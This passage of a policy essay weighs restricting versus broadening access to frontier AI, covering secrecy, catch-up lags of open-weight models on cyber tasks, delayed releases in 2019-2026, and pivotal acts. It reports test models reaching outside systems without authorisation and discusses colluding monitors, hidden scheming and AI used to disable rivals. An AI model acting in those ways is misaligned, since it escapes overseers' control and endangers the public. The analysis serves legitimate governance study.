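The people who control access can also misuse that control in much smaller ways. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) gives an example from the launch of Anthropic's Fable 5. When a question touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the service switched to a weaker model and notified the user. When it detected signs of distillation, which can help a rival train its own model, it switched without notifying anyone. AI researchers objected, and within two days of the launch Anthropic apologised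 and made the switch visible.

The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, raises a similar worry about the US government. An executive order of June 2026 set up federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. The order came soon after a public clash over military use of Anthropic's Claude, and the Stimson Center warns that such powers can also be used to discipline companies that don't cooperate. Neither case resembles a coup. But researchers could object to the silent switch because Fable was a public product, and they couldn't have done so with a model that only Anthropic's staff used.

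### The case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, once thought that openness about AGI would be bad for humanity because it would set off a race that someone careless or ruthless would win. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, he explained why he had changed his mind.

He expects the first company that builds AGI to hide it for at least some months. He guessed that leading companies already typically announced a new ability three to nine months after gaining it. With AGI, a company's leaders would have more reasons to keep quiet, including the risk that the public would be angry, that competitors would speed up, or that someone would shut them down. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

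Under secrecy, only a few dozen people would work on finding out whether the system was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. According to Kokotajlo, engineers can find and fix alignment failures as they go if the AI doesn't try to conceal them. But once the AI is more capable than its overseers and has broad permissions, a single failure that it conceals could be catastrophic, and he expects hurried development to produce several. He thinks the group will most likely end up trusting a misaligned system.

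If the system did turn out to be aligned, the same few people would hold unprecedented power. Telling the president wouldn't solve this. Kokotajlo points out that the project's leaders have a selfish reason to do so, because a president who is already involved will see a whistleblower as a traitor. He also doubts that good intentions would last. Leaders who had made reckless decisions on the way to AGI might fear being put on trial if they gave up power, and could ask their AI how to avoid it.

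Kokotajlo still accepts that a race is dangerous, but he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless of what anyone announces. He also doesn't expect secrecy to keep foreign governments uninformed, since Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

The comparison with Stalin works well for a project's existence and for what its AI can do. It is less convincing for the weights and the code, because a government that knows about a system still has to build or steal one. Kokotajlo takes this into account, since he wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and outside scientists to study them, but doesn't want terrorists to have the weights. His case is against secrecy, so someone could accept all of it and still favour delaying broad access.

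Kokotajlo's position does conflict with MIRI's research closure. Yudkowsky feared that a few leaked ideas would save a rival most of the work, while Kokotajlo thinks that publishing test results and safety arguments would tell rivals little they couldn't find out by spying. Both could be right, because test results reveal much less than a system's design does. The hard case is alignment research by outside scientists, who may need to know how a system works to judge whether it is safe.

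*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* goes further and defends wide deployment against people who would reserve the strongest AI for national security or for a company's own research. Its author, who has ties to OpenAI and Harvard, argues that these uses are the riskiest, so a company that trusts its AI to help defend a country or train its own successor should also be able to make it safe enough for the public. A system with a billion users faces attacks that an internal one doesn't, but a failure in a closed setting is more likely to go unnoticed.

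This is persuasive about misalignment but not about misuse. The essay's answer to misuse is monitoring, because a North Korean intelligence officer who risks only a refusal may as well try an American model, but one who fears exposing the plan probably won't. Monitoring would be less effective against people who expect to die in their own attack. It also requires the developer to see the traffic, so it doesn't work with open weights.

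Restricting access might even help start a war. In a scenario from the same essay, terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and a panicked US government withdraws all new models from general use. The best systems then work only on national security and on building better AI, and rumours spread about what they can do. China stops publishing its models and begins a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. The scenario is fictional, but it doesn't require anyone to act out of character.

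### One project or several

A government could try to prevent a race by merging the leading companies into one project. With no domestic rival close behind, the project could use its lead to work on safety. Yudkowsky imagined an extreme version, a single global project with far more computing power and talent than anyone else, which could spend ten or more extra years on alignment. He called this "unrealistic" and told people not to try to create it, because he expected the attempt to produce another dangerous competitor, run by people he wouldn't trust with the result.

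Merging also tends to spread the weaker partner's habits. If one company screens its staff thoroughly and the other only has them sign confidentiality agreements, the merged project includes unscreened staff. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of the other requirements.

Concentrating development in a single project could raise or lower the risk of theft. If four projects each had an independent 10% chance of having their model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 34%. A single project would be safer if its own risk were below that, as it might be with a government's help. But it would also have a larger staff, and having all the best work in one place would make it an obvious target for hostile intelligence services.

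Foreign rivals would remain in any case. The Stimson Center argues that the United States showed other countries it could cut them off at will when it barred foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, and that some may turn to Chinese AI as a result. Exclusive control by a single American project would give those countries a stronger reason to switch and would give China a larger market.

The main advantage of having several projects is that they can check one another. A company can test a rival's claims about safety and hire its unhappy employees, and a legislature that distrusts one supplier can ask another for help. But this works only while the projects have similar abilities. Yudkowsky's adequate project is two years ahead of everyone else. If the AI Futures Project is right that the step from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts takes a year and a half, the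 leader could complete it before its nearest rival had begun, and the rival would then be unable to check the leader's work.

A long lead provides time for safety work but removes protection against the leader. This is perhaps the hardest problem for the claim that a small group is safer, because the argument for delay depends on both. One possible solution, which Kokotajlo favours, is for the leading developers to gain the time by agreeing to go slowly together. They could then stay close enough to watch one another. But inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from research that makes AI more capable, which is difficult, and very intrusive inspection could itself concentrate power.

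### Misaligned systems behind closed doors

The break-in at Hugging Face, which no rule about customers could have prevented, was one of several similar incidents. In 2026, models still being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside systems without authorisation. These companies are among the most likely members of any controlling group, so the incidents are evidence against the assumption that a small group would at least keep its own AI under control.

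They don't establish that the models had hidden goals. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes the misalignment of current models as "bounded". A model may cheat at its task, or break obvious limits to finish it, but it generally doesn't pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal. A model that breaks limits this way could still do great damage to whoever was in its way.

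A developer's ability to control its AI depends partly on whether misalignment stays bounded. Suppose a monitoring model misses 20% of another model's violations. Three such monitors would together miss only 0.8% if they failed independently. But if the models shared a secret aim and colluded, three monitors would be no better than none. The essay accepts that such scheming might emerge as AI improves, and recommends looking for it throughout training, before a model becomes good at hiding it.

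Restricting access helps a little with misalignment because there are fewer copies of the system, it has fewer connections to the outside world, and the developer can shut it down. But the danger from the controlling group's own use remains unless the group limits that too.

### Safeguards on the controlling group

Supporters of restriction can reply that the group needn't be secret or unsupervised. Kokotajlo wants companies to promise that, once their AI passes certain scores, they will publish their best internal results and give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model in internal use. Companies would also publish a "safety case", a document explaining why they believe they aren't endangering the public, and let their employees criticise it openly.

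A flaw in a model is more likely to be found if more people look for it. If each of 30 insiders has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 26%. If 10,000 outsiders each have only a 0.05% chance, that figure rises to 99%, provided that they don't all look in the same places. But outsiders can't test a model they don't know about, so a dishonest company could show them one system and use another. They also have no vote, and Kokotajlo concedes that the same tiny group would still make the decisions, though more people would take part in the discussion.

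Dividing authority among independent bodies could make control by a small group safer. Suppose three bodies have to approve any major new use of the AI, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an attempt to seize power. If they judge independently, all three approve it 0.1% of the time. If one person can appoint and dismiss them all, the figure could be close to 10%. Requiring all three to approve would also block some good proposals. If each independently approves a sound proposal 90% of the time, all three approve it only 73% of the time. A sensible compromise might require all three to agree before the group expands its use of the AI, but allow any one of them to stop that use.

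These bodies would need powerful AI of their own to keep up. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* suggests using AI monitors for secret government work, because an auditor can erase a monitor's memory afterwards and nobody can overwhelm it with documents. This is promising as long as the group being supervised didn't also build the monitor, which could then be secretly loyal to that group. Having more than one developer would make this easier to avoid.

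Developers can also publish rules for the AI's conduct, including what it will refuse to do for their own leaders. Insiders will have to settle these questions anyway, including whether the AI should obey official instructions from people who have turned against the public, and whose side it should take in a conflict between the government and the company. If they publish their answers in advance, other people have a chance to object.

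The essay argues that an AI's good character probably can't prevent a seizure of power. An AI in a classified facility can't read the news or talk to a neighbour, so it may not realise what its work is for. Military users will want systems that refuse less. And an AI that leaked state secrets whenever it judged this to be right would itself be dangerous. These are strong objections to an AI that acts as a whistleblower, but weaker ones to an AI that only declines to help. Refusal would restore some of the protection that reluctant officials used to provide. But this protection depends on outsiders being able to check that the model in use still has the published rules, because whoever controls its training can remove them.

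### A group drawn at random

Nobody gets to choose which group wins the race to transformative AI. People who support restriction may picture a careful group in control, perhaps the one they would choose, but a fairer test is to imagine a group drawn at random from those likely to win.

Suppose ten projects are equally likely to win. Seven are fairly trustworthy and would each have a 0.5% chance a year of seizing power, two would each have a 2% chance, and one would have a 20% chance. As in the earlier worked example, misuse and accidents add 1% a year under restriction, broad access carries a total risk of 3% a year, and the dangerous period lasts three years.

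| Arrangement | Total risk over three years |
|---|---|
| Broad access | 8.7% |
| Restriction, with any of the ten in control | 9.9% |
| Restriction, with the worst project out of the race | 5.4% |
| Restriction, with safeguards that halve the risk of a seizure of power in all ten | 6.7% |
| Restriction, with safeguards that halve it in all but the worst | 8.8% |

Seven of the ten projects would be safer than broad access, but one is dangerous enough to make the draw as a whole riskier. If only the better projects adopt safeguards, restriction becomes about as safe as broad access. Voluntary promises are likely to have this effect, since the project that most needs restraining has the least reason to make or keep them. In this example, safeguards are worth having mainly if they bind the worst plausible winner, and that probably requires law and inspection.

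The numbers are invented and may be biased toward either side. A race might favour projects that cut corners, in which case treating the winner as a random draw makes restriction look safer than it is. But a developer that opened its models to everyone could secretly keep a better one for itself, so broad access wouldn't remove the danger of a seizure of power either.

Safeguards are also easier to agree on before one project takes the lead. While the ten projects are level, each has a 90% chance of losing, so each has a selfish reason to accept limits on whoever wins. Once a project is two years ahead, it no longer has that reason, and the others may be unable to make it accept limits.

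## How long access can be held back

A controlling group can keep its own AI private, but other developers will go on building theirs. The argument for delay works only if, until the acute risk period is over, the group stays ahead of every rival that would give the public unrestricted access.

### Why powerful AI gets cheaper

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain how abilities spread in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer invests an amount $i$ in computing power for training and gets a model with performance $p$. Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms provide more performance per unit of computation. Together they determine a function

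$$p = f_t(i),$$

whose value for any given investment rises with time $t$.

A fixed level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more people can afford to train a model that reaches it. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the *access effect*. They also describe a *performance effect*, in which a fixed investment buys more performance each year, so the biggest investors keep moving ahead.

In one hypothetical case, a leading company is the first to gain a new ability and keeps its lead even though the ability eventually reaches everyone. By the time a smaller company can afford it, the leader has advanced further, and by the time an individual can afford it, both companies are well ahead.

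Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Computation per dollar doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. At those rates, the total cost halves roughly every six and a half months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could then match the leader's current model in about 22 months, and one with a hundredth of the budget could do so in just over three and a half years.

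Real followers have caught up faster. In a table of models from the research organisation Epoch AI, Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, scores within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 on a general index of ability. Moonshot released it less than six months after GPT-5 and, by Epoch's estimates, used about an eleventh of the computation. If algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months, a saving that large would take more than two and a half years. Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and algorithms for language may improve faster than those for images. But followers can also draw on leaders' work. Pilz, Heim and Brown's basic model assumes that all developers train their own systems and benefit equally from new techniques, but they note that employees change companies, spies may steal model weights, and some large developers publish theirs.

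The lead grows when the leaders increase their spending faster than everyone else, as they have done for years. It shrinks when an ability has a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so further investment gained almost nothing and anyone could catch up. Some dangerous abilities may work the same way, since an AI that can already break into most small companies' networks has little left to gain at that task. The lead also shrinks if the leaders put safety ahead of new abilities, as proponents of delay want them to.

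### The most a delay can gain

Suppose a leading model gains a dangerous ability and its developer withholds that ability for $D$ months. A rival that doesn't restrict access reaches the same ability after $G$ months, which is the catch-up lag. Attackers can use whichever system opens first, so the delay gains at most

$$\min(D,G)$$

months. If the developer waits longer than $G$, honest users still go without its system while attackers use the rival's.

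Access can be held back only until the fastest unrestricted rival catches up. If one follower publishes its weights, the others' caution makes no difference. A government can't extend this limit by restraining only the leading companies. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones. Such a review can lengthen $D$, but lengthening $G$ requires restraining the rivals too, perhaps through an international agreement.

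A pause in development has the same problem. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect a joint pause by the leading developers to work only while few others can build the models the leaders have stopped building. The longer the pause lasts, the more developers can afford to build them. This is especially troubling if the danger is a model that nobody can control. Even if the leaders recognise the problem and refuse to run such a model, a less careful developer could build one a few years later.

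Holding back access for months covers only a small part of an acute risk period that lasts years. In the earlier worked example, broad access carried a total risk of 8.7% over three years, and a restriction that held throughout cut this to 4.4%. If rivals made the restriction useless after six months, the total would be 8.0%, and most of the benefit would be lost.

A short delay can still be valuable if defenders finish their work in time. Suppose defenders begin work as soon as the ability to carry out an attack exists, and that once attackers get this ability, the hazard of an attack is 10% a year until a defence is in place. The table gives the chance that the attack comes before the defence.

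| Time defenders need | Risk with no delay | Risk with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 4.1% | 0% |
| 1 year | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 5 years | 39% | 36% |

Six months could be enough for a large software company to repair its products. It would do little for people waiting five years for a vaccine, although advocates of delay are often most worried about biology. Even for software, a delay helps only if defenders know about the AI's ability and have the means to respond, and the delay doesn't provide either by itself.

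### Estimates of the catch-up lag

Most current estimates compare the best open-weights models with the best closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent findings on particular abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only computer security.

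| Ability | Open models compared | Lag | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Leading models, as of October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | Leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| Computer security | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Computer security | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
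| Computer security | GLM-5.3 (2026) | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Models tested in September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test, a set of 70 short tasks and a simulated company network it calls "The Last Ones". On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading model for computer security even when it was new.

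AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has only a few simulated networks. But a long attack on a network is closer to what a criminal would do, so it would be unwise to plan around the four-month figure alone or to treat seven months as the worst case for the open models. AISI also cautions that its estimate can't predict whether open models will soon repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

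The next open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, narrowed the gap. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it before Moonshot published the weights, and they describe the tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 in AISI's earlier tests, so by this measure Kimi K3 was roughly level with a model five months older.

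People also disagreed about how close GLM-5.2 had come to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported excitement in Silicon Valley that it could match Opus 4.8 at working through a task independently. CAISI found it less capable in computer security. Both could be right, since a model may be good at office work and programming without being equally good at breaking into networks.

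By November, some tests showed only a small gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports a test by the evaluation company Vals in which an OpenAI model available only to approved users met about 81% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins. A DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73%. The OpenAI model's lead was larger in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company's network to reach another's. It met 27 of the 31 objectives there, and the DeepSeek model met 21. But an attempt cost $2 or $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker could afford many more tries with the weaker model.

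Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test by the Israeli firm A Security in which open models did best. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications, and no closed model found more than 86% in an average run. But the closed models came only from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and did not include Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber. The test indicates that closed models available to the public no longer lead at this task, but it provides little evidence about restricted ones.

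For computer security, it is reasonable to plan on open models trailing the leading ones by about half a year. The true lag could be longer, because these estimates start from a model's release, and leading companies may have had its abilities privately before then. Kokotajlo guessed that companies announce an ability three to nine months after gaining it. If so, an open model that trails by six months in public is nine to fifteen months behind. Defenders benefit from that extra time only if the company warns them before it announces the model.

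An attacker also doesn't need a data centre for long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the leading models within a year. A rule that tracks large collections of chips could slow the developers who train new models, but it would miss someone running an old one at home.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a dangerous ability spreads. She agrees that terrorists might use AI to attack power grids or make biological weapons, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she disagrees that governments should indefinitely keep such abilities from spreading. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose doing this by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

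Toner separates policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed ability. Training the most advanced model will probably take an enormous amount of computing power, so a government can watch the few companies able to do it. Helping a novice make smallpox is a fixed ability, and the computing power needed to reach it keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world where making a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first watch a few mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. A permanent restriction on a fixed AI ability would become similarly intrusive and less and less effective.

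She would rather use the buffer to prepare. Governments could train power grid and water system operators, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and build factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also treats adaptation as necessary alongside controls on what AI can do.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the date when an ability becomes widely available, which is why Toner supports keeping leading models private for months or years. They can also forecast the ability earlier, so that defenders start preparing before any model has it. Unlike secrecy, forecasting doesn't require rivals to cooperate, but the forecast has to be specific enough for a hospital or a power company to act on.

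Toner doesn't think this approach is certain to work. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several dangers might also emerge at once. She limits her argument to misuse because societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people. If misalignment is the main danger, defenders would have to use the buffer to learn how to control such machines, and there is little reason to think half a year would be enough.

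Her account nevertheless improves on a common argument that a company should wait "until it is safe", which gives nobody else anything to do in the meantime. A buffer has an expected end, so people can ask whether the defences will be ready by then.

### Delayed releases from 2019 to 2026

Developers have delayed access several times, which gives some idea of how long a delay lasts in practice. The first well-known case was GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. About six months later, two graduate students at Brown University published a copy of the full model that they had trained themselves. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. For the last three months of the nine-month delay, anyone could download the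 students' copy.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to about 50 organisations. It said it would need safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses before it could open a model of this kind to everyone. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that abilities like the model's would soon spread.

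OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos Preview. It matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, though a post reproduced by Mediafax reports that it scored lower on CAISI's ExploitBench, with 40.7 to Mythos Preview's 57.2. GPT-5.5 was a hosted model with safeguards, so attackers couldn't use its abilities as freely as those of a downloaded one. But its release shows how little control one company has over when the public gets a given level of AI.

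In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. It withdrew both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US order of 12 June against foreign users. Selected users regained access to Mythos 5 about two weeks later.

GLM-5.2, which anyone in any country could download, drew wide attention during those two weeks. At about the same time, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would greatly accelerate cyber threats within months. According to Axios, infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the Five Eyes no longer thought anyone could confine these abilities to well-meaning users.

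GLM-5.2 was still much weaker than Mythos at attacking networks, so "moot" goes too far. But the timing shows that one government can do only a limited amount to hold back access. The suspension cut off foreign researchers and companies that had been using Anthropic's models lawfully, while an attacker abroad could still get the best open model.

OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, a few weeks after launching it for government-approved customers. Since September it has limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and in November it also restricted access to GPT-6 Cyber, its more specialised model. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, so the gap between approved users and the public had widened two months after Astra's launch.

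| Release | Reason for the delay | Who had access | Condition for opening | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full model (2019) | Fake news, spam and impersonation | OpenAI and research partners | Evidence about misuse of the smaller versions | 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Attacks on software | About 50 organisations | Safeguards against the most dangerous uses | About 2 months, until Fable 5; some abilities stayed restricted |
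| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12 June 2026) | A US ban on foreign users | No customers at first | Government permission | About 2 weeks for selected users of Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | The US government's request | Customers the government approved | The government's agreement | A few weeks, until 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities (September 2026) | A "Critical" cyber rating | A limited group of testers | No date; access depends on vetting | Continuing in November |
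| GPT-6 Cyber (November 2026) | A "Critical" cyber rating | A handful of vetted customers | Next, the upper tier of OpenAI's security programme | Continuing |

Even a company that normally publishes its weights may delay a release. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. The weights were public by September. Z.ai's delay may have helped defenders more than an equal delay by a leading American company would have, because the best open model determines when the catch-up lag ends.

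### How the delays ended

OpenAI withheld a whole model in 2019 and did so again at first with GPT-5.6, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the longest delays in 2026 have applied to particular abilities. The public can use Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra for nearly everything except advanced work on cyberattacks and, in Fable's case, some questions about biology and chemistry. A company can withhold an ability much longer than a whole model because it still earns money from ordinary customers.

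Of these delays, only GPT-2's ended because the developer decided the danger was smaller than it had feared. Anthropic opened Fable 5 once it had safeguards for the model, although software was still full of flaws. The government permitted Mythos 5's return. GPT-5.6 reached the public with safeguards only weeks after its restricted launch, too soon for defenders to have changed much. The argument for delay is that access should open when the world has become safer, but in practice developers have opened it when they thought the product was safe enough to sell or when a government let them.

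Open models may catch up on a restricted ability before its developer releases it. Lambert wrote in October that GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for over a month, had reached the level of Mythos Preview. That would mean open models took about five months to catch up. He may have overrated GLM-5.3. If Epoch AI counts its lag of six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release, the model had only caught up with the leading models of early 2026, which came before Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, a record for an open model but still behind the leading models.

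Lambert first argued that even if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights by accident in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no collapse. A wave of disclosures of serious software flaws followed, which people called "Black October", and hackers appeared to have stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. At the end of October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" understated how expensive and difficult the work ahead would be.

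These events don't settle whether the delay was worthwhile. Defenders disclose flaws to repair them, so a wave of disclosures might mean that restricted access was working. Lambert points out that cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before AI could write attacks. Nobody can observe what would have happened if attackers had been able to download Mythos in April, when far fewer of these flaws had been found.

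Some evidence suggests that defenders used the time. The post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a paper that compared 13 large American firms with early access to Mythos Preview and 267 Chinese technology firms without it. The American firms each disclosed about 36 more flaws a month than the 29 they would otherwise have disclosed, an increase of about 120%. Finds by their in-house security staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. But Anthropic had chosen the 13 firms, and they may have differed from the Chinese ones in many other ways. The gain was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China. The number of flaws disclosed is also a poor measure of how many users the firms made safer.

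Disclosing a flaw can even help attackers until users receive the fix. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could analyze security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and work out how to exploit the flaws behind them. It produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. If a Firefox user visited a malicious website, the attacker could copy files from the user's computer.

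Defenders have less time than open models' lag behind stronger ones suggests, because an open model that is too weak to discover a flaw by itself may still be able to exploit one that a fix reveals. Each fix that defenders make with a stronger model's help can therefore expose people who haven't installed the fix. Software companies could reduce this danger by delivering fixes to users sooner after publishing them, but that wouldn't protect equipment too old to patch.

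### What longer delays would have to withstand

One reason the cases so far are only a partial test of the argument for delay is that the models weren't transformative AI. Even the models of 2026 probably couldn't have ended civilisation, so the absence of disaster after their release is weak evidence of what would follow the release of something much stronger. It also doesn't show whether restriction would have prevented a disaster.

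The delays were also short and mostly concerned computer security, where defenders can repair a flaw in weeks or months. Nobody has tried to withhold a biological ability for the years it might take to develop vaccines. A company that withholds hacking skills gives up a small part of its business, but one that withheld transformative AI would be refusing to sell perhaps the most valuable product ever made. Investors, customers and governments would put far more pressure on it to open access. Some might also object to letting a company decide who benefits.

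The leader's margin over its rivals could also be very different. Mythos Preview was 16 days ahead of a closed rival and about half a year ahead of open models, while MIRI's founder described an adequate group as having a two-year lead. If AI speeds up its own development, a lead of the same length could mean a much larger gap in ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that AI's computer security abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a leader six months ahead has about 2.4 times the ability of its follower. If progress became five times faster, the same six-month lead would give it more than 80 times the ability. A leader with that advantage might find and repair nearly every flaw that its followers' models could exploit.

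If followers had similar AI to do their research, they would speed up too, and the lag might shrink to weeks. Whether they had it would depend partly on access. A company that sold its best AI researcher to everyone would help its rivals catch up, and it could lengthen the lag by keeping that one ability private. Keeping hacking skills private has much less of this effect, so the delays of 2026 can't show how large it would be.

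## Ways the period could end

Delaying broad access by six months or two years achieves little unless something removes the danger in the meantime. Proposals for removing it range from a single dramatic act by one company to decades of work on ventilation, vaccines and software. The argument for delay also requires the risk to stay low once everyone can use powerful AI, and several of the proposals would remove the immediate danger without meeting that requirement.

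### A pivotal act

In MIRI's 2017 account, a small project uses limited, aligned AGI to develop a technology that ends the acute risk period. People at MIRI later called this a *pivotal act*, a single step that decisively improves humanity's position.

Yudkowsky made the case for a pivotal act in 2022. He guessed that two years after one group gains the ability to destroy the world with AI, five more will have it. If any of them builds a misaligned system, everyone may die, however careful the first group was. He concluded that the first group has to stop the others. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI weak enough to be safe for that reason alone would be too weak to stop them. If a weak AI were enough, Yudkowsky argues, people could probably stop them already.

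His usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this. He chose it as a slight overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need, and because it sounds as frightening as he thinks such acts are. He has also said he would accept an AI able to carry out a pivotal act even if it had almost a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, since he thinks the current course will almost certainly lead to extinction.

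Critch agrees that one unsafe project could kill everyone. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he argues that a company which plans to shut down its competitors by force does harm long before it acts. It has to hire people willing to hack or sabotage others, and they will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders or, as the company grows, to trust one another. Some will leave and reveal the plan, and other companies will then fear an attack and hurry to build AGI first. If the company still builds AGI first, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop them.

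Critch also thinks the argument for a pivotal act overlooks an alternative. He says the leading company will probably develop abilities on the way to AGI that astonish influential people who had doubted the danger. The company can demonstrate these abilities and help governments regulate the technology. Critch supports humanity having ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AGI developers to build them.

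Many of the replies discussed whether governments would listen. One reader said that people who favour a pivotal act imagine a world like the present one, in which most institutions don't share their concern, and that "humanity should do X" isn't a plan. Another complained that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without considering how hard it would be to get every major government to act together. Critch answered that his critics were still judging the act without counting the harm done by intending to carry it out.

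Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, compared a pivotal act to putting out a fire, which people rightly do before asking everyone's opinion (comment on *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, So8res, 2022). But an AI company would lack the legal authority that a fire brigade receives before a fire starts.

How much Critch's objection matters depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Suppose a project needs two years to prepare its act, and racing between companies carries a 3% risk of catastrophe each year. If news of the plan doubles that annual risk, the total over the two years rises from 5.9% to 11.6%. Someone who thinks humanity otherwise has a 90% chance of dying will consider this increase small. For someone who puts the danger at 9%, it would offset most of what the act could gain.

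Critch himself suggests a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each make part of the change. For example, they might secure the internet and install devices around the world that disable computers running rogue AI with an electromagnetic pulse. Yudkowsky asked in reply who would control these devices, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. Another commenter pointed out that a pulse weapon without a nuclear warhead still uses explosives, so a false alarm about an AI in China could mean firing something very like a missile at China.

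These questions are fair, because anything able to stop every rogue AI on Earth involves a great deal of force. Still, if several states each control part of the system, one of them can refuse to take part in an abuse, a check that would not exist if a company had carried out a pivotal act alone.

A successful act would also leave the question of access open. It would deal with other people's misaligned AI, but the project would still have to control its own. If the project then published its model's weights, it would give everyone the technology it had taken from its rivals. It could perhaps safely sell a service with safeguards, but broad access would have to wait for some further change.

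Bensinger has suggested a gentler act that might bring about such a change, in which the project would use its AI to help scientists copy human brains into computers. The copies could think much faster than people and solve the remaining problems. A commenter doubted that this would be ready in time, because it would require experiments on real brains and dangerous AI might arrive before they were done.

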